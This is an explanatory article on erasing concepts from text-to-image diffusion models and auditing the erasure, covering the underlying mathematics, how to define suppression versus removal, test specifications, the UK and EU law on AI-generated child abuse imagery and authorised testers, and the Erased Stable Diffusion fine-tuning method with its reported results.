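# Concept erasure in diffusion models and how an audit can verify it

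## Concepts in a diffusion model, and what erasing one means

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that makes a picture from a written description, the prompt, by starting with random noise and removing the noise step by step. Research on erasure usually uses Stable Diffusion as its example, and anyone can download that model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the network). Such models train on very large collections of captioned images from the internet, and they learn to draw things that their makers or other people don't want them to draw, such as nudity, a living person's face, an illustrator's style or a trademarked character. Concept erasure means changing a model, or the way it runs, so that it stops generating one chosen concept and keeps its other abilities. A concept is a recognisable kind of visual content, defined in practice by a set of reference images.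 The original model is the model before the change, and the edited model is the model after it.

The direct way to erase a concept is to remove the unwanted pictures from the training data and train the model again. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) report in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* that one such retraining, for Stable Diffusion 2.0, took 150,000 GPU-hours, which is why researchers are interested in altering a finished model instead. Judging whether an alteration has worked requires some idea of how the network turns a word into a picture.

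### Adding noise and taking it away

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the scheme that many later models adapt. Training begins by damaging images. Take an image $x_0$ and a number of noise levels $T$ (they used 1,000). The noisy version at level $t$ is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is random Gaussian noise of the same size as the image, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is a number, fixed for each $t$, that falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as $t$ rises. When $\bar\alpha_t = 0.25$, the image has a weight of 0.5 and the noise a weight of about 0.87. At the last level of their schedule, the image's weight is roughly 0.006, so almost none of the image remains.

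The denoising network, written $\epsilon_\theta$ with $\theta$ for its weights, receives the noisy image and the level $t$ and predicts the noise. Training minimises the average squared error of that prediction:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\epsilon,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2\right]$$

Each training step adds noise at a randomly chosen level to a randomly chosen image, has the network predict that noise, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the prediction error.

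To generate an image, the sampler (the procedure that runs the network) starts from pure noise $x_T$ and works down through the levels. In the version that Ho and colleagues use, each step is

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the factor for a single level ($\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of these factors up to $t$) and $\sigma_t z$ is a small dose of fresh noise, which the final step leaves out. The step removes part of the predicted noise, and the network then looks at the slightly cleaner result.

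A prediction of the noise is also a prediction of the finished picture. Rearranging the first formula gives

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

and *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a textbook, treats the two kinds of prediction as mathematically equivalent. This bears on what it means for a model to "have" a concept. The ability to draw cats consists of noise predictions that, step after step, lead from noise to a cat. That ability is a property of the weights as a whole, and nobody can point to the entry for "cat" and delete it.

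### How the prompt reaches the picture

Running all this on full-size images takes a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, therefore first train an encoder that compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers, its latent $z$, and a decoder that turns a latent back into an image. With a compression factor of 8 along each side, a 512 by 512 pixel image becomes a 64 by 64 grid. Noising and denoising use the same formulas on $z$, and the decoder runs once at the end. Stable Diffusion uses this design.

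The prompt reaches the diffusion model through a text encoder, a separate network that splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a vector for each. In Stable Diffusion's text encoder, a token's vector can also contain information about the tokens before it.

Cross-attention connects these vectors to the image. At many layers of the denoising network, every position in the latent grid produces a query, and every text token produces a key and a value. In matrix form,

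$$Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\qquad K = W_K\,\tau(y),\qquad V = W_V\,\tau(y)$$

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $\varphi(z_t)$ stands for the image features at that layer, $\tau(y)$ for the token vectors of prompt $y$, $d$ for the length of the query and key vectors, and the three matrices $W$ are learned weights. The softmax turns the match between one query and all the keys into shares that add up to 1, and the position receives the values mixed in those shares. With the prompt "a cat on a sofa", a position where an animal is taking shape might match the key for "cat" most strongly and so receive mostly the value for "cat". Roughly, then, keys settle where a word acts and values settle what it contributes.

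Self-attention uses the same formula, but queries, keys and values all come from the image features. It lets one part of the picture influence another, so that a left ear matches the right one. Text doesn't enter directly, but it has already affected the image features through earlier cross-attention layers. Stable Diffusion's denoising network is a U-Net, which shrinks the grid in stages and then enlarges it again. The rest of the network consists largely of residual blocks, which combine information from neighbouring positions.

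Newer models often replace the U-Net with a transformer, a network built from attention layers. *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (Zarei, Basu et al., 2025) describes how some of these models (PixArt-α and SANA) keep cross-attention, while FLUX processes the text in a separate branch and merges it with the image in shared attention layers. An erasure method that edits cross-attention weights has to be adapted for a model like FLUX, which has no exact equivalent of those weights.

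### Guidance

Left to itself, a network with cross-attention tends to follow the prompt rather loosely. Classifier-free guidance strengthens the prompt's effect. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, train a single network both with and without the condition, by replacing the condition with an empty one in a random share of training steps. At generation time the sampler runs the network twice per step, once with the prompt $c$ and once with the empty prompt $\varnothing$, and exaggerates the difference:

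$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,t) + s\,\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,t)\right]$$

Suppose that for one number in the latent grid the network predicts 0.20 with the empty prompt and 0.30 with "a cat". At a guidance scale of $s = 7.5$ the sampler uses $0.20 + 7.5 \times 0.10 = 0.95$. At $s = 1$ it would use the plain prediction of 0.30, and at $s = 0$ it would ignore the prompt. A negative scale moves the image away from cats: $s = -1$ gives 0.10. (Ho and Salimans write the formula with $w = s - 1$, so the same run has a strength of 6.5 in their notation. A reported guidance strength means little without the formula that goes with it.)

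*Generative Models* (2026) describes guidance as trading diversity for a closer match to the prompt. A batch of strongly guided images therefore covers a narrower range than the network can produce, so it is incomplete evidence of what the network can do.

The formula also shows one way an erasure can work. If an edit makes the network's prediction for "a cat" the same as its prediction for the empty prompt, the bracket is zero, and raising the guidance scale can't steer the image toward a cat. The model draws whatever it would have drawn with no prompt. That may occasionally be a cat, because the edit didn't change the empty-prompt prediction.

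### Base models and small add-on files

Much of what people share online is a modification of a popular model. Changing all the weights of a large network takes a lot of memory, and the result is a file as large as the original. LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced for language models, leaves the original weights alone and learns a small addition to them. For a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the new matrix is

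$$W' = W_0 + BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and the rank $r$ is small. A matrix of 768 by 768 holds 589,824 numbers; with $r = 4$, the matrices $B$ and $A$ together hold 6,144. $B$ starts at zero, so training sets out from exactly the original model.

Only $B$ and $A$ need to be distributed. *What Lurks Within?* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives the size of a rank-32 LoRA file for Stable Diffusion 1.5 as about 25 MB, against around 5 GB for the full model. The file works only when loaded with the base model, so an auditor usually has the base model for comparison and has to say which combination of base model and LoRA the verdict covers. A LoRA can add a concept to a model or erase one, but an erasure kept in a separate file lasts only while that file is loaded. Merging $BA$ into $W_0$ and distributing only the sum avoids this, though anyone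 who also has the file can subtract $BA$ again.

### Where a concept could reside

Suppose someone wants to erase cats from a model like Stable Diffusion. One option is to edit the text encoder, which turns "cat" into a vector that may already carry much of what separates a cat from a dog. The edited encoder could map "cat" to the vector for "dog". But the denoising network would be unchanged, so any other input that made it generate cats would still do so.

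Another candidate is the pair of cross-attention matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$, which link text to image by translating the word's vector into something the image layers respond to. Gandikota and colleagues call the cross-attention weights "a gateway to the prompt" and contrast them with the layers that work on the image alone. They compare two similar pictures of a car, one from a prompt containing the word "car" and one from a prompt without it. Cross-attention's contribution to the car depends on whether the word is present, while self-attention contributes features of a car in both cases. The image layers, meaning self-attention and the residual blocks, are therefore a candidate too. They may hold the shape of a cat's head and the way fur meets a background, regardless of the prompt.

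The concept may also be spread across all of these. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They corrupted the subject word's vector with noise, then restored the original activations (the numbers a layer passes on) one layer at a time to see which layer made the picture follow the prompt again. The follow-up, *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024), reports that the location differs between models, and Zarei and colleagues add that it differs between concepts within one model. A location found in one model therefore cannot safely be assumed to hold in another.

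For erasure, a concept's exact location matters less than the fact that an edit can block the concept somewhere other than where the network stores it. For example, cutting the link between the word "cat" and the image layers stops cats from appearing on request, even if everything about how a cat looks is stored elsewhere.

### Suppression and removal

If an edited model draws a dog whenever a user asks for a cat, it could have been changed in two very different ways. An engineer may have altered $W_K$ and $W_V$ so that "cat" produces the same keys and values as "dog", leaving all the weights in the self-attention layers and residual blocks unchanged. Or the network may no longer be able to form a cat at all, and draws a dog because that is the closest thing it can still draw.

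The first network is an example of suppression, meaning that the concept no longer appears in images made under the tested conditions. The second is an example of removal, meaning that the network can no longer generate the concept under any conditions. A claim of suppression is incomplete unless it lists the tested conditions. A single picture of a cat refutes a claim of removal, but no number of pictures without cats can prove it, because the claim covers all conditions.

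The image depends on the weights, the text vectors, the starting noise, the guidance scale, the sampler and, in some uses, a picture that the user supplies for the model to complete. A tester who writes a thousand prompts about cats varies the text and usually the starting noise, but leaves the rest unchanged. If no cat appears, that is evidence that the edit did not fail outright. It does not show whether the concept was suppressed or removed, because a network edited in either way would give the same result on these prompts, and more prompts of the same kind would not settle the question.

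The quality of the replacement image also doesn't show whether a model has lost a concept. A model can produce a coherent picture after losing the concept or by steering around a concept it can still draw. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) calls the first mechanism destruction and the second avoidance. According to the paper, a coherent picture without the concept is usually taken as a sign that the word has become meaningless to the model, because a diffusion model given random letters also produces a coherent picture.

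Some definitions of erasure ignore this difference. Carter (2025), in *TRACE*, counts a concept as completely erased when prompts containing its word give the same distribution of images as the original model gives with a neutral word in its place. He then proves that making the keys and values of the two words equal in every cross-attention layer is enough to achieve this. The first network above does this with "dog" as the neutral word, so it satisfies the definition perfectly even though its image layers are untouched. The proof also assumes that only the word's own vector carries information about the word, but in a text encoder where later tokens absorb information from earlier ones, the vectors after "cat" can carry some of that information too. The definition is a reasonable standard for what users see when they type ordinary prompts, but not for removal, because it refers only to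 prompts and the images they produce.

In the definition of removal, "under any conditions" has to mean any way of running the network with its current weights. It cannot include further training, because training on enough photographs of cats would teach a network to produce cats even if it had never produced one before. A cat that appears after such training therefore does not by itself show that the network already had the ability.

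### Three places to intervene

An engineer who wants to keep a concept out of the images can filter the output, steer the run or change the weights.

A filter is a program separate from the model. It may check the prompt before generation, or it may be a detector, a classifier that decides whether a generated image shows the concept, and withhold the images it flags. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) objects to filters mainly because they leave the model unchanged and are easy to get round. How serious this objection is depends on who runs the filter. On a website that keeps the model on its own servers, the operator runs the filter and users cannot access it. Once people can download the weights, they can choose whether to run the filter. The first version of Stable Diffusion came with one, but Gandikota and colleagues note that users could easily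 disable it because the code and weights were public.

Steering leaves the weights unchanged and alters the calculation at each step, for instance by adding a term to the guidance formula that pushes the prediction away from the unwanted concept. Because it acts during generation, it can produce an image without the concept where an output filter would return nothing. Like a filter, it can be bypassed by anyone who downloads the weights, because the extra term is in the sampler's code and users choose their own sampler. Filters and steering can at most suppress a concept such as "cat", because the network that can draw a cat is unchanged.

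A change to the weights is saved in the model file, so every copy of the file includes it. Gandikota and colleagues claimed on these grounds that their method "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights", but later researchers have disputed the claim. An edited set of weights has no separate component for a user to turn off, but it can still contain most of what the network needs to draw the erased concept, as the dog-for-cat network with altered keys and values does for cats.

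## Deciding what must go, what must stay and what may be tested

An erasure project needs a written specification before anyone edits the model's weights. "Erase cats" leaves open whether a lion counts, what a user who asks for a cat on a sofa should get, whether the model may get worse at drawing foxes, and how many cats it may still produce before the erasure counts as a failure. A team that answers these questions after seeing its results will tend to favour the model it has already made.

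### The boundary of the concept

Most requests for erasure begin with a name, and a name covers too little. Users type synonyms, or describe a thing without naming it. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text Prompts*, point out that a prompt with a related meaning but different wording can bring back a concept after an edit that relied on one word. Their method, TICoE, therefore starts from a list. A language model expands "church" into phrases such as "gothic church", "ancient stone church" and "church tower", and the text encoder turns each of the $N$ phrases into an embedding $e_i$, the set of token vectors for that phrase. During training the method mixes them in random proportions:

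$$e_c = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i e_i,\qquad w_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i = 1$$

With two phrases and weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the mixture lies between the two and closer to the first. The erasure thus covers the region between the phrases as well as the phrases themselves. (The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of drawing random shares that add up to 1, with concentration $1/\tau$. According to the paper, a high $\tau$ gives nearly equal weights. With that formula it gives the reverse, a mixture dominated by a few phrases, so anyone reusing the method should check the code.)

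The list of phrases limits how wide the region is. The example phrases in the paper all contain the word "church", so "a stone building with a steeple and rows of pews" may well fall outside the region. A specification should include descriptions that don't name the concept, and some benchmarks supply them.

Even a long list of phrases describes what users ask for, not what the images show. Yuan and colleagues instead define a concept by a small set of reference images, and a model has the concept if it can generate recognisable images that match them. This definition suits shared add-on files, whose makers can choose any trigger word and need not reveal it. But whoever picks the references decides what the concept is. If every reference shows a tabby from the front, two honest testers can disagree about whether a hairless cat seen from behind matches.

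Li and colleagues generate their reference images with the original model, using prompts such as "a photo of a church", and call the results unbiased. That is doubtful, because the images show only what one model produces from the plain name and leave out churches it produces only from more specific prompts. It is safer to add images from other sources, including borderline ones, and have two people independently sort them into "counts" and "does not count".

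"Mickey Mouse" is a good target by this standard. A few dozen pictures define him, and two people shown a new picture will nearly always agree on whether it shows him. Some choices remain, such as whether to count a hat with round ears, or the 1928 version, whose US copyright has expired. "Disney characters" is a much worse target. The characters have no common look, so no small reference set can represent them, and an auditor who finds no Mickey or Elsa has learned very little about whether Goofy remains. The boundary also depends on ownership, which isn't visible. Kermit became a Disney character when Disney bought the Muppets in 2004, but his appearance didn't change. It is more practical to list the characters by name and give each one its own references and verdict. Yuan and colleagues similarly concentrate on specific, recognisable entities because moderators and lawyers usually pursue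 a clearly defined character or person.

### What the model should draw instead

Li and colleagues state the erasure problem formally. For any candidate weights $\theta'$, let $C(\theta')$ be the average log-probability with which the model produces images of the concept when the prompt includes it, and let $R(\theta')$ be the corresponding average for images from prompts that leave the concept out. With $\theta$ for the original weights, the edited weights $\theta^*$ should satisfy

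$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta'}\ C(\theta')\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad R(\theta') \approx R(\theta)$$

The formula aims to make pictures of the concept unlikely when a prompt asks for it, and to leave the model's output for all other prompts unchanged. It doesn't specify what should appear instead when, for example, the erased concept is a church and someone asks for one. The model will always draw something, so someone has to choose the replacement.

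The empty prompt is the easiest replacement for an erased concept because nobody has to think of a substitute, but the user may get a picture unrelated to the request. Some methods push the model's output past what the empty prompt would give, in the direction opposite to the concept. Li and colleagues do this, so a team using their method has to look at the output to find out what replaces the concept.

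Replacing the concept with a broader category, such as "cat" with "animal", keeps more of what the user wanted, but the category still includes the concept. If 15% of the original model's pictures of "an animal" show a cat, an edit that makes "cat" behave exactly like "animal" will still produce cats 15% of the time, even though it worked as intended. Replacing "Mickey Mouse" with "cartoon mouse" could produce the erased character much more often.

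A near neighbour, such as "dog", mostly avoids this and preserves the rest of the scene. But it can create a new problem when the concept is a person or a style. If the model generates one actor's face in response to another actor's name, the actor whose face appears has grounds for complaint, as does an illustrator whose style is substituted for another's. For a person, a broad replacement such as "a woman" is usually better.

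Before editing the model, the team can check any candidate replacement with little effort by generating a few hundred images of it with the original model and counting how many show the concept to be erased.

### What must stay

The constraint in the formula covers every prompt without the concept, which is too many to test. Researchers often use 10,000 or 30,000 captions from COCO, a public collection of captioned everyday photographs, and check that the edited model still draws what the captions describe. Li and colleagues object that most things in COCO have little to do with the erased concept, so a model could lose everything that resembles the target and still score well. In their example, erasing "gun" should leave "camera" intact. They propose a separate score for things that look like the target or appear in similar settings. They consider the risk greatest for methods that train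 on reference images, because the model may learn to suppress a shape, a pose or a background along with the object.

A retention list should therefore start with the concepts closest to the target and then add more distant ones. For "church" it would include mosques and temples, which are close in meaning, lighthouses, which have a similar outline, and wedding dresses, which often appear in the same photographs. For a person's name it would include other people with the same first name. Writing the list can also show that the target is poorly defined. TICoE's phrases for "church" include "church tower", so a team that copies them has to decide whether the model must still be able to generate a town hall's clock tower.

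### Pass marks and access

"No cats" isn't a complete pass mark, because its meaning depends on the number of images. If none of $n$ independent images shows the concept, the highest true rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is the $p$ that solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05,\qquad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If none of 30 images shows the erased concept, the model could still produce it in nearly 10% of images. With 300 images, that limit falls to 1%. These limits are too low for two reasons. Images from the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so ten of them carry less information than ten images from ten prompts. The detector also misses some images that show the concept. If it misses one cat in ten, 300 images without a flag support a limit of about 1.1% instead of 1%.

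Checking retention takes many images, because the auditor is looking for a small drop between two models. Suppose both the original and the edited model draw a recognisable fox 88% of the time. With 300 images from each, chance alone can move the measured difference by about 5 percentage points in either direction; with 1,000 from each, by about 3. If a rule allows foxes to get at most 5 points worse, an auditor with 300 images per model can't reliably tell whether the edited model meets it.

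Auditors should also run the erasure test on the original model. If that model draws a cat for 95% of the direct prompts but only 30% of the indirect ones, then finding no cats when the erased model is given the indirect prompts is weaker evidence of erasure, and the specification can require more indirect prompts.

What an auditor can conclude depends on their access to the model. An auditor who can only type prompts into a website can support, at most, a claim that the concept is suppressed. To test whether it has been removed, the auditor needs the model's weights to change the text vectors, start from other noise or read activations inside the network. To compare the model before and after editing, the auditor also needs the original model. The auditor should keep some test prompts secret from the people editing the model, who could otherwise tune it to pass the test.

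### A specification for umbrellas

The umbrella is a harmless object with an awkward boundary. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Decision | Entry |
|---|---|
| Counts as an umbrella | A hand-held canopy on a shaft, open or closed, in any medium |
| Does not count | Fixed garden and beach parasols, awnings, tents |
| References | 60 images, 15 of them with closed umbrellas; two people sort them separately and drop any they disagree on |
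| Requests to test | "umbrella", "brolly", "parapluie"; "a man keeping dry under something he holds over his head"; "Mary Poppins floating above London" |
| Replacement | "Raincoat", if under 2% of the original model's raincoat pictures contain an umbrella; otherwise "hat" |
| Must stay | Garden parasols, tents, walking sticks, raincoats, mushrooms, jellyfish, rainy streets, and 1,000 everyday captions |
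| Pass mark for erasure | No umbrella in 600 images from 600 different prompts |
| Pass mark for retention | For each neighbour, a drop of at most 5 points, with 1,000 images from each model |
| Access | Weights of both models; the auditor withholds 200 of the 600 prompts |
| Claim | Suppression for prompts of these kinds; a claim of removal needs further tests |

Prompts for rainy streets need special care because the original model probably adds umbrellas even when the prompt doesn't mention them, and the edited model shouldn't. A retention score that rewards similarity to the original model's pictures would count the missing umbrellas as damage. The auditor should instead check whether the picture still shows a street in the rain.

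### Content that nobody may generate for a test

The umbrella specification assumes that the auditor is allowed to generate 600 test images, but generating even one image of child sexual abuse material may be a crime.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK charity that finds child sexual abuse material and works to have it taken down, is the main public source of figures. It reports finding more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026), citing The Guardian, gives the counts as 6,310 and just over 4,500 still images. The figure of 8,029 for 2025 in IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) includes videos, so it isn't comparable. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) gives 3,443 videos for 2025, a rise of 26,385%, which implies 13 the year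 before. These figures cover only what analysts examined, and the amount in circulation is unknown.

The factsheet also reports that some of the images come from ordinary models that offenders have trained further on abuse imagery or on pictures of a particular child, and then sold. The IWF found one web page with links to such models for 128 named victims.

UK law already prohibits making, possessing or distributing these images, however they were made. According to an article on the legal site Mondaq, Parliament extended the law to "pseudo-photographs" in 1994, so it covers an image that looks like a photograph even if the child never existed. This law makes no general exception for developers testing whether a safeguard works. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) acknowledges that companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they run such tests,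 and therefore can't tell when a safeguard has failed.

#### UK offences that concern the model

The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* extends the criminal law on child sexual abuse images to the tools used to make them. In England and Wales, section 72 makes it an offence to make or adapt a thing for use in creating such images, or to possess or supply such a thing. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information and a service, so a LoRA file would qualify. Parallel sections cover Scotland and Northern Ireland. The Act provides defences for work to prevent, detect or investigate crime, for the intelligence agencies and for the regulator Ofcom.

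This offence, in section 72 of the Act, was still not in force in the official text of 25 August, although some press coverage treats it as if it already applied. The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, as the law firm DWF notes in *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), but only certain parts took effect on 29 June. Under the Act's commencement section, section 72 needs a further order from the Secretary of State to take effect.

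The government says the offence targets people who optimise models for abuse and won't criminalise AI developers. Daniel Jackson, a criminal lawyer quoted by Mondaq, expects this distinction to be hard to make because many models can produce both lawful and illegal pictures.

Section 99, in force since 29 June, bears more directly on erasure. It criminalises making, adapting or supplying a generator of fake intimate images of a person, with a penalty of up to three years in prison. The test is whether a reasonable person would consider that the maker or supplier intended the generator for that use. Defendants have a defence if they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent its use for such images without the person's consent. A documented erasure that passed an audit looks like useful evidence of such steps, but it is unclear whether a court would find it sufficient.

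#### Authorised testers

Sections 111 and 112 address the testing problem by allowing the Secretary of State to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. These sections have also been in force since 29 June, but nobody can rely on the defence until the regulations exist and the tester holds an authorisation. Parliament must approve the regulations, but individual authorisations don't need a vote.

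The planned scheme fits concept audits well because it covers tests of both whether someone built a system to make prohibited material and whether a system can be used to make it. The second kind of test extends the scheme to general-purpose models. Authorisations may carry conditions and fees, and the regulations may make breaching a condition a crime punishable by a fine. According to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, ministers will be able to designate AI developers and charities such as the IWF as authorised testers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has developed a safety protocol with the child-protection organisation Thorn.

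Regulations may create a defence to any offence on a list that includes making and possessing indecent images of children, as well as the model offence in section 72. Section 99 is not on the list, so a tester who adapts a model in a way that section 99 would cover has to rely on that section's defences, unless ministers use their power to extend the list.

#### The EU and the United States

In June 2026 the European Parliament and Council provisionally agreed to make it a crime to design or adapt an AI system specifically to produce child sexual abuse material, or to acquire, possess or distribute such a system. The penalty is up to two years in prison, according to Mondaq. Separately, the EU's amended AI rules ban AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate imagery from 2 December 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

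In *Ashcroft v Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the US Supreme Court struck down as unconstitutional a ban on certain virtual images made without any real child, because the main reason for such bans was to prevent abuse during production. Congress passed a narrower law, the PROTECT Act, in 2003, and according to Mondaq, the legal status of photorealistic AI images is unresolved. It would be unwise to read *Ashcroft* as permission to run generation tests, because the case concerned images made without real children, and a tester can't know in advance whether a model will reproduce a real child's face from its training data.

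#### Testing without making the images

A developer without authorisation to test for abuse imagery can erase a broader concept that is lawful to test. For example, if a product does not need to generate nudity, the team can erase nudity altogether and test the model with prompts about adults. These tests give only indirect evidence about whether the model can produce abuse imagery, and little evidence if someone has since retrained it.

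An audit could also avoid generating pictures. PAIA, the method of Yuan and colleagues, examines how the network processes noisy versions of reference images, which appears to avoid the offence of making an illegal image. The rest of this paragraph is inferred from the method and the statutes, because neither Yuan and colleagues nor the government documents discuss the two together. The audit needs reference images of the concept, and an ordinary company would commit an offence by holding them. The UK Home Office has a database of known abuse images from police investigations, with millions of files. A body with lawful access to such material could run the audit on a developer's model and return only a score. Regulations under section 111 could in principle also let an authorised tester hold reference images, because possession is among the listed offences.

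Avoiding finished pictures may not settle the legal question either. A noise prediction can be rearranged into an estimate of the clean image, so an audit that stores its predictions may be storing something close to a picture. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* treats data that can be converted into a photograph as a photograph in its rules on orders to delete intimate images. That definition serves a different purpose, but it is enough reason to take legal advice before saving any intermediate results.

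## Erasing a concept by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning briefly continues the training of a finished network with a new goal. Erasing a concept this way takes about ten to a few thousand small updates to the weights, each meant to lower a number called the loss. The choice of loss determines what the model draws in place of the concept and how much worse it gets at drawing everything else.

### Erased Stable Diffusion

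Gandikota and colleagues published Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) in 2023, and later methods still borrow its loss. It needs no images, only a short text that names the concept, such as "Van Gogh". The engineer starts with two identical copies of the model. One copy, with weights $\theta$, stays frozen and acts as the teacher. Training changes only the other copy, with weights $\theta'$. Each update has four steps:

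1. The trainable copy starts from random noise with the concept's prompt $c$ and stops at a randomly chosen noise level $t$, which leaves a half-finished picture $z_t$.
2. The frozen copy predicts the noise in $z_t$ twice, once with the prompt $c$ and once with the empty prompt $\varnothing$.
3. A formula combines these two predictions into a target that points away from the concept.
4. The trainable copy predicts the noise in $z_t$ with the prompt $c$, and the update moves that prediction slightly closer to the target.

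The target is the guidance formula with a negative scale:

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,t) - \eta\,\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,t)\right]$$

Here $\eta$ is the erasure strength. The loss, which *FlowErase-RL* (2026) writes out in full, is the average squared distance between the trainable copy's prediction and this target:

$$L_{\text{ESD}} = \mathbb{E}_{z_t,c,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t,c,t) - \epsilon_{\text{target}}\rVert^2\right]$$

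(Notation varies. Gandikota and colleagues write $\theta^*$ for the frozen weights, while some later papers use the same symbol for the edited ones.)

Suppose that for one number in the latent grid, the frozen copy predicts 0.2 with the empty prompt and 0.5 with "Van Gogh", so the name adds 0.3. At strength 1 the target is $0.2 - 1 \times 0.3 = -0.1$. The trainable copy also predicts 0.5 at first, so it begins with a squared error of 0.36. At strength 3 the target would be $-0.7$. At strength 0 it would be 0.2, the same as the empty-prompt prediction, so the name would stop having an effect.

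Ordinary guidance then magnifies the change. Before the edit, the guided prediction for a Van Gogh prompt at a guidance scale of 7.5 is $0.2 + 7.5 \times 0.3 = 2.45$. If the edit reaches its target and leaves the empty-prompt prediction alone, the guided prediction becomes $0.2 + 7.5 \times (-0.3) = -2.05$. Guidance now pushes the picture away from Van Gogh as hard as it used to push towards it. This helps explain why ESD can replace a concept with something quite unrelated.

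The target comes from a statement about probabilities. Gandikota and colleagues want a distribution of images in which each image $x$ becomes less likely the more clearly it shows the concept:

$$P_{\text{new}}(x) \propto \frac{P_\theta(x)}{P_\theta(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

If the original model in effect gives one image a 90% chance of being a Van Gogh and another a 1% chance, dividing by those numbers at strength 1 makes the second image 90 times more likely relative to the first. At strength 3 the factor is $90^3$, or 729,000. Bayes' rule turns $P_\theta(c \mid x)$ into a ratio of $P_\theta(x \mid c)$ to $P_\theta(x)$, up to a constant. Taking the gradient of the logarithm then gives

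$$\nabla \log P_\theta(x) - \eta\,\left[\nabla \log P_\theta(x \mid c) - \nabla \log P_\theta(x)\right]$$

At each noise level, such a gradient equals the predicted noise times a negative constant, so replacing the gradients with noise predictions gives the target above.

#### ESD-x and ESD-u

The same loss has different effects depending on which weights it updates. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, while ESD-u (the "u" stands for unconditional) trains the other layers of the denoising network, including self-attention and the residual blocks.

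When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style with ESD-u, traces of it also disappeared from pictures in other artists' styles. ESD-x removed the style mainly when the prompt contained his name. They therefore recommend ESD-x for a named style, and ESD-u for something that must not appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it, such as nudity. ESD-u suits the umbrella from the specification above, because the model probably adds umbrellas to rainy streets unprompted, but the auditor should then expect more damage to images of parasols and mushrooms.

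In early tests, all on Stable Diffusion 1.4, fine-tuning removed most nudity but also made the model worse at drawing ordinary objects. On 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, many of which don't mention nudity, a detector found exposed body parts in 796 of the original model's images and in 134 after ESD-u at strength 1, a reduction of 83%. The reduction was 88% at strength 3 and 92% at strength 10. Over the same range, the damage to ordinary objects grew much faster, with a classifier's accuracy on them dropping by 7% at strength 1, 14% at strength 3 and 34% at strength 10.

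To test the erasure of artists' styles, 13 people rated on a five-point scale how confident they were that a picture was by the same artist as five genuine works. Imitations from the original model averaged 3.21, and pictures from models edited with ESD-x averaged 1.12. Other genuine works averaged only 3.85, so the raters were not fully confident even about those.

Whole classes of object were harder to erase. Across ten classes, the share of images that a classifier recognised as the erased object fell from 78.2% to 12.6% on average, while recognition of the other nine classes fell from 78.2% to 63.2%. Results varied widely by class. Erasing the French horn cut its recognition from 99.6% to 0.4%, but also cut recognition of the other classes from 75.8% to 49.4%. Recognition of churches fell only from 73.8% to 54.2%, because the edit tended to remove the crosses and leave the buildings.

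#### Problems with the target

ESD's loss refers only to the concept being erased, so other concepts are preserved only to the extent that a short training run at a low learning rate leaves them unchanged. *CRCE* (2025) criticises ESD for ignoring how concepts relate to each other.

Another complaint concerns the negative direction itself. *All but One* (2023) found that ESD tended to replace the erased concept with something unrelated and to disturb the layout of other pictures. Kim and colleagues had already proposed Safe self-Distillation Diffusion, which drops the negative term and moves the prediction to the empty-prompt prediction, 0.2 in the example. According to *All but One*, that method also distorted pictures before it erased well. *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) speculates that negative guidance is also why ESD left some nudity behind,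 since other methods that use negative guidance had the same difficulty. That is plausible, but the methods share other features too.

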